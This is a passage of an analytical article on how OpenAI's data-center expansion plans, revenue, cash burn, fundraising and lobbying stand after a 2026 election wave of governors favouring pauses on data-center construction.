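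Sam Altman, the chief executive, sounded more conciliatory on November 16. He said that Silicon Valley's pitch about AI had missed the mark, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman acknowledges public anger over data centers* (2026). He was criticizing how the industry has presented AI, without conceding that it should build less. OpenAI's 457 MW supply contract with TensorWave followed the same day.

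### The reported review of 2027 capacity

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives were discussing whether to revise their forecast of computing capacity for 2027. One person familiar with the talks said they took place on November 4, the day after the election, according to Radar Digital's summary of the report, *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). OpenAI had not announced any decision to cut capacity or to postpone or cancel a project.

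Friar's promise is compatible with the reported talks, because a company can keep spending while expecting less capacity by a given date. For example, if OpenAI had expected 6 GW by the end of 2027 and now expected 5 GW, it could still pay for all 6 GW and receive the last gigawatt in spring 2028. Her claim that nothing had significantly affected the company is harder to reconcile with the report, unless the executives had concluded by then that little would change.

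The talks concerned 2027, which is slightly odd because the new governors' pauses would mostly delay sites due in 2028 or later. Ray Rike and Peter Buchanan (2026) made the same point about the whole industry in a newsletter, *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*. They expected a huge amount of capacity to open in 2027 whatever the voters wanted, and thought the uncertainty would start in 2028.

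One possible explanation is that the 2027 forecast was already too high. In December 2025, Oracle moved the completion of some of OpenAI's sites from 2027 to 2028, largely because of shortages of labor and materials, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028* (2025). The total amount that Oracle would build didn't change, Tom's Hardware reported. There were delays across the industry too. In May 2026, JPMorgan found that more than 60% of the data center capacity planned for completion in 2027 wasn't yet under construction, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Falls Way Behind in Data Center Build Out* (2026). The article attributed the delays to supply backlogs and scarce power as well as fights over permits.

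The election could still affect OpenAI's expansion in 2027 at a few sites. The Milam County site in Texas may still need approvals, and so may some sites where OpenAI rents capacity from cloud companies.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any cut since the talks. Its two largest projects moved forward in November, with the votes in Effingham County and Pike County.

### Is demand growing fast enough?

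Friar said on CNBC that "the demand for AI is real" and that disputing it was "a losing argument". Her main evidence was that OpenAI's business had grown 70% from the second quarter to the third, and that enterprise demand had doubled. Other reports were more mixed. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) gave the quarter's revenue and loss. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) collected the more recent figures, most of which came from anonymous sources.

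| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 70% growth | Revenue from July to September, compared with April to June | Anything after September |
| $10 billion in revenue | Sales over the same three months | The cost of making those sales |
| $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss | The cost of running the business, minus revenue | Costs that the company excludes, often including employees' stock |
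| About $50 billion in annualized revenue | Revenue over a short recent period, scaled up to a year | Whether sales will continue at that rate |
| $45 billion cash burn in 2026 | Cash spent beyond the cash coming in, as OpenAI projects it | How much of the spending pays for future growth |
| $130 billion on the balance sheet | The money OpenAI has available | How much of it OpenAI has already promised to others |

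The revenue figures are consistent if growth was fast in the summer and then stopped. Sales of $10 billion in a quarter are equivalent to $40 billion a year. The annualized figure was already near $50 billion by about the end of September, and it was still there at the end of November. Friar's 70% figure can therefore be correct but still be weak evidence of demand when she spoke, five weeks after the quarter ended.

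The next quarterly result could mislead in the same way. If annualized revenue stayed at $50 billion through December, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter and could report 25% growth over the third quarter, even though sales had been flat since September.

OpenAI's revenue could be flat because it lacks the computers to serve more customers, rather than because customers have lost interest. New data centers would fix that shortage. But the Journal blamed at least part of the slowdown on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, although it came out only in November and so can't explain much about October. Forlini also reported that Google was quietly taking market share. Those are problems with OpenAI's products, which more data centers wouldn't solve. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" and that its advertising business was expanding quickly.

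Demand for AI is also different from demand for OpenAI. If a business switches from OpenAI to Anthropic, somebody still has to run the computers that serve it. Friar could be right that the industry needs more data centers even if OpenAI has ordered too many.

OpenAI's spending plans depend on fast growth. It told investors in February that it would spend around $600 billion on computing, but a July presentation put the figure at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026) cited a lower July projection from the Journal of $750 billion through 2030. The two July figures may cover different years or different kinds of spending.

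The July presentation also lowered OpenAI's projected cash burn to $278 billion, even though planned spending on computing rose 43%. OpenAI must therefore have expected much more revenue or large savings elsewhere. At the end of November, annualized revenue was about 20% below its internal expectations, which implies that it had planned on roughly $62 billion.

Some people inside OpenAI had doubts well before the election. In April, the Journal reported that the company had missed its own targets for revenue and new users. Friar had told colleagues that OpenAI might be unable to honor future computing contracts if growth didn't speed up, according to Quartz (2026). Bisnow reported that board members were pushing for more caution while Altman wanted to keep expanding quickly. Altman and Friar called the Journal's account of a divide between them "ridiculous". The company's spending projections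 still rose three months after the Journal's report.

### How long the money would last

At this year's rate of spending, OpenAI's $130 billion would last almost three years. The company is in a stronger position than when analysts projected, according to Tom's Hardware, that it could run out of cash by mid-2027. But it expects to burn $278 billion, more than twice what it has. Investors will have to supply much of the difference unless OpenAI borrows it or cuts its spending.

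By October 31, before the vote, OpenAI had lowered the target for its current funding round by $10 billion, to about $20 billion, because some investors had cut their commitments during a fall in AI stocks, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). On CNBC, Friar rejected suggestions that OpenAI had scaled back its fundraising. In early December, the company was still struggling to complete the round at the lower target, even after reducing the valuation it wanted, according to a Financial Times report that Forlini cited.

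Even if OpenAI completes the $20 billion round, the money would pay for only 0.4 GW of computing capacity at the $50 billion per gigawatt that executives quote. OpenAI can expand at the planned speed only if partners such as Oracle and SoftBank keep financing most of the construction and chips. A stock market listing in 2027 could raise more. Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their initial price in early December, so investors will evidently still buy stock in an AI company if they believe it will grow.

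### What a delay would cost

The cost to OpenAI depends on who causes the delay. If a state holds up a site that OpenAI has agreed to rent, the developer may lose money first, as SB Energy would under the Pike County lease. A developer that had borrowed $40 billion at 7% interest for a gigawatt of capacity would owe $2.8 billion in interest for each year of delay, before it received any rent. It could reduce that cost by waiting to buy the chips, which make up much of the price of the capacity.

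A one-year delay to 1 GW of capacity might cost OpenAI about $10 billion in sales, since in 2025 it had a little over $10 billion in annualized revenue for each gigawatt. That assumes customers are waiting for the capacity, which is less certain because revenue was flat in the fall. OpenAI would also avoid the cost of running the computers during the delay. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, so a delay could reduce its losses for a while, although much of that spending goes to research and staff.

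OpenAI would have a more serious problem if the capacity arrived on time and the company couldn't pay for it, a possibility that reportedly worried Friar in April. OpenAI's contract with Oracle alone is worth $300 billion. The public doesn't know how far OpenAI can postpone its payments or what it would owe for canceling. Oracle and its lenders have planned around the money, and a lender that doubts OpenAI can pay will demand a higher interest rate on the loan for the next site.

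A moratorium could therefore help OpenAI in one respect, if it delayed payments until revenue had caught up. It would hurt OpenAI most if competitors got their capacity on time and took its customers. A statewide halt covering every company would make that less likely, though rivals with more sites elsewhere would still have an advantage.

### OpenAI's alternatives

Of OpenAI's options, finishing the sites that already have permits has the most evidence in its favor. Crews were working at six of them in April, and the pauses the new governors promised mostly concern new permits. But all seven original Stargate sites together would provide only about 9 GW, less than a third of OpenAI's 30 GW target for 2030, so OpenAI would still need more capacity.

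If OpenAI looked for friendlier states, it would have fewer to choose from than before the election. In 12 states, the winning or leading candidate for governor had called for a pause on data center development, according to The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry*. Those states include Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Michigan and New Mexico, where OpenAI has eight of its nine sites. Kansas and Alaska, which normally vote Republican for president, are also among the 12, so a Republican-leaning state isn't necessarily a safe choice.

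OpenAI has moved planned capacity before. In March it dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site from 1.2 GW to around 2 GW, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, possibly because it wanted room for newer chips elsewhere. Sachin Katti, who oversees OpenAI's computing infrastructure, said the company had chosen to put the extra capacity in other locations, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*. OpenAI made that change before construction, and leaving a site costs far more once it has buildings and power lines.

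Google is also moving into a new state. It announced on November 5, the same day as OpenAI's community commitments, that it would invest $17 billion in its first data center in Wyoming. Wyoming has the smallest population of any state, so a large site there can have fewer neighbors. But Google must have chosen the location before the election, so the project is evidence that the company is still expanding, not that it is fleeing hostile voters.

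Google can also afford such a project more easily than OpenAI, because it has a profitable advertising business, while OpenAI loses money and has just struggled to raise $20 billion. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned in June to raise $80 billion by selling shares, so building at this speed strains the richest companies too. The Wyoming site is also fairly small by OpenAI's standards. If the $17 billion includes the chips, it would buy about a third of a gigawatt, roughly a tenth the size of the Effingham County site.

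OpenAI has been moving toward renting more capacity for most of the year. *OpenAI Reshuffles Leadership Amid Data Center Strategy Reset* (Oladimeji, 2026) reported that the company reorganized its infrastructure teams in March as it shifted toward leasing from cloud providers. One reason for the shift was that investors had balked at the upfront cost of construction, according to Tom's Hardware. In July OpenAI announced the Effingham County project, its first as lead developer, but its data center chief, Chris Malone, left soon afterward as the company moved further toward leasing, according to Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts*.

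The TensorWave contract fits this pattern, and its capacity should start to arrive in the first half of 2027, sooner than OpenAI could build a site from scratch. Cloud companies need land, permits and power too, so renting doesn't avoid the political problem. It does spread the risk over more places, and it puts more of OpenAI's capacity outside its November 5 commitments.

A related option is to retrofit small existing facilities, which Nvidia was turning toward after the election, according to Hess (2026) in *US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies*. That could avoid some fights over land. Small sites suit answering users' requests better than training a large model, which needs thousands of chips close together.

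The evidence for building abroad is weaker. OpenAI has a worldwide capacity target, but by April it had already pulled back from projects in Britain and Norway. Reuters mentioned that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was considering a larger data center project in Brazil. That shows other countries want the business, but a Chinese company faces different limits on where it can build and which chips it can buy. OpenAI doesn't appear to have moved any American project overseas because of the election.

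OpenAI could also use less computing power, for example by training fewer large models or limiting free use of ChatGPT. No announced plan suggests it will, and the company raised its spending projections in July. The reported talks on November 4 are the closest thing to evidence of such a change, but they concerned how much capacity OpenAI would have, not how much it would need. Slower growth could still force OpenAI to cut back, because a company that can't use all its computers has little reason to order more.

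### The American Infrastructure Alliance

OpenAI is also trying to influence what states allow. A month before the election, it formed a lobbying group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, with SoftBank and the investment firm Blackstone. The group's first job is to stop states from blocking AI data centers, according to *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026).

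When Cawley's article appeared on October 2, the threat came from Republican Governor Greg Abbott as well as Democrats, since both of his pauses in Texas were in force. Neither pause singled out OpenAI, so the alliance was responding to opposition to data centers in general.

The group's aim is compatible with most of what OpenAI has asked states to do. A state can impose the Policy Blueprint's rules on costs, secrecy and reporting and still let companies build. OpenAI therefore seems to want states to regulate how companies build data centers, but not whether they may build them.

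That position is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to let residents' input shape its projects. Residents who can refuse a data center can demand more in return for accepting it. If the alliance weakened their power to refuse, communities would have less leverage to negotiate the noise limits and payments that OpenAI says it supports.

The alliance could lobby governors and legislators to reject moratoriums, which would leave states free to write their own rules, or it could ask Congress to override state moratoriums. A broad federal law against blocking data centers might also prevent a state from refusing a permit to a developer that hadn't met the state's conditions, and it would undercut the state rules that OpenAI supports. Such a law has little chance in a Democratic Congress, so the alliance will probably have to work mainly with state governments.

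The alliance's members also have different interests there. SoftBank develops sites through SB Energy, so it would pay some of the costs that OpenAI wants states to impose on developers. The Texas legislative session that begins in January could show how much of OpenAI's program the alliance supports. If the alliance fights not just the moratorium that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants but also her data center laws, it will be opposing some of the state rules that OpenAI has endorsed.
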